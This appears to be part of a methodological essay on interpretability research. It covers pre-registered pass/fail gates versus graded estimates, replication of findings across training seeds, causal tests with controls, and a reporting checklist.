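Shi and colleagues called agreement reliable if the lower 95 percent bound on the share of agreeing pairs was above 0.9, unreliable if the upper bound was below 0.8, and undecided otherwise. Each training run belonged to only one pair. Under this rule, it takes at least 29 pairs, or 58 training runs, with no disagreements to call agreement reliable, but two disagreeing pairs out of two are enough to call it unreliable. A project with five or ten seeds has too few pairs to show reliable agreement this way and should not adopt the rule.

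### A gate that stopped a false win

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, published an experiment by Mayner with a gate declared in advance. *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compared ten ways of grouping small pieces of a network's weights into mechanisms. The prediction was that Fisher cosine, which groups pieces by how they affect the output, would beat coactivation, which groups pieces that matter on the same inputs.

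Outperforming a baseline that doesn't work would mean little, so Mayner required the coactivation baseline to distinguish pairs of pieces from the same mechanism from other pairs with an AUC of at least 0.60. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | 20 published networks | 27 artificial test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation's score on the gate | 0.997 | 0.474 |
| Gate | passed | failed |
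| ARI of coactivation with the correct grouping | 0.992 | −0.001 |
| ARI of Fisher cosine with the correct grouping | −0.012 | 0.361 |

On the published networks, the predicted method did no better than a shuffled control, which had an ARI of −0.001. Coactivation was nearly perfect there, so Mayner declared the prediction refuted. Fisher cosine appears to win in the artificial cases, but the gate ruled out that conclusion because coactivation was not working in those cases.

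A planned test on a language model with 67 million parameters gave no verdict. The plan required that no document appear in more than one part of the data, but the dataset didn't record which text came from which document. Mayner reported this and wrote a separate protocol for an amended question, rather than relax the requirement and present the result as that of the planned test.

The gate was lenient. Another of the ten methods, based on Hellinger distance, scored 0.71 on the pair test and would have passed as a baseline, even though its ARI was −0.014, no better than chance. Also requiring a minimum ARI would have excluded it.

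### Pass or fail, or a graded estimate

The main argument for a gate is that it limits what a researcher can decide after seeing the data. Without a gate, researchers could call a corrected agreement of 0.50 a success or a failure depending on whether they hoped for replication or doubted it. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) recommends written plans for machine learning because researchers make choices that depend on the data and sometimes reuse test data by accident. A gate also suits decisions with only two options, such as whether to switch on a monitor.

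Researchers don't always follow the plans they write. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of 92 published preregistered studies, only 15 of which kept fully to their plans. A precise decision rule makes departures easier to spot. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* recorded the statistic, the threshold and which cases would count, along with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes to the files.

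A graded estimate keeps information that a pass/fail threshold discards. Agreements of 0.79 and 0.81 are practically the same, but a threshold of 0.80 separates them. Determining which side of a threshold a value is on can also take a very large number of interventions. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the number needed grew with the inverse square of the value's distance from the threshold, so halving the distance quadrupled the number of interventions.

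A strict pass-or-fail rule can also count a test that could not run as a failed prediction. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) repeated two declared tests on three new training seeds, and one seed replicated by the declared rule. The other two seeds had between three and nine suitable cases for one of the tests, which required at least ten. One of these two seeds met all the predictions of the other test but still counted as not replicating. The rule should therefore have a separate outcome for tests with too little data.

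The two approaches work well together. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) first requires an effect to have the same sign in both halves of the data, then ranks the remaining effects by the smaller of their two sizes. The sign rule is a weak filter because pure noise passes it half the time, but the ranking moves such effects down the list.

For clusters and kernels, it makes sense to use pass/fail checks for the conditions that make a comparison interpretable, such as sufficient reliability and a working baseline. Agreement across seeds is better reported as an estimate with an interval, alongside the result of any decision rule set in advance.

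### One model, or models in general

Low agreement across seeds can refute a claim about a training procedure, but it has no bearing on a claim about a single trained model. Sellam and colleagues draw this distinction, and they count the architecture, the training data and the weight initialization method as parts of the procedure. The invented kernel supports the claim "this model represents 'drill' as similar to 'saw'" if its distance between the two words is reliable, even if the result differs in other seeds. The claim "predicting the next word teaches models to group tools together" is about the procedure, so testing it requires several seeds.

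Explaining a finding about one model often involves making a claim about training. If the researcher says that the model groups tools together because the grouping helps it predict words, other models trained to predict words should tend to group tools together too. If they don't, that counts against the explanation but not against the observation that the first model groups them.

For a claim about how one deployed model uses the structure, reliability is still not enough. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), observing activations can establish only an association with behavior. Changing them can show the average effect on behavior over a set of prompts. To test whether the model uses the difference between animals and tools, the researcher could remove the direction that separates them and measure how the model's predictions change.

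Such a test needs a control, because any change to the activations might disturb the model. Vicidomini removed the part of certain layers' output that lay along a truth direction. Later activations then separated true from false statements better in 17 of 18 cases, with an average AUC gain of 0.014. The effect was small, but general disruption is unlikely to explain it, because removing a random direction changed almost nothing.

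A causal claim about one network can be correct even if it fails in another seed, because networks that solve the same task can need different numbers of units to carry the relevant information. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks that all solved the same task perfectly. At a threshold of 0.9, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

If automated tools could analyze every important model directly, a developer who monitors one model would not need replication across seeds. Someone who wants to explain how networks learn would still need it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* argues that making sense of all those analyses would require a theory of which models resemble each other, and in what respects.

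*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) notes that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single point in training, so nobody knows whether their results hold for another seed.

### What to report

- The exact claim, its level, and whether it concerns one model or a training procedure
- Which scores, thresholds and exclusions the researcher fixed in advance, and every later change
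- The numbers of inputs, contexts per input, analysis seeds and training seeds, and what each training seed changed
- The floor, and how the researcher measured it
- The split-half result before and after correction, and what the halves shared
- The agreement for each pair of networks, with an interval that treats networks as the independent units
- The ceiling, and the corrected agreement beside the raw value
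- The results over a range of thresholds and, for clusters, several numbers of clusters
- For SAEs, the share of features that recur across seeds, which Barez and colleagues recommend giving alongside the reconstruction error
- For claims about what a model uses, the result of the causal test and its control
- Tests that failed, and separately those that had too little data to give an answer
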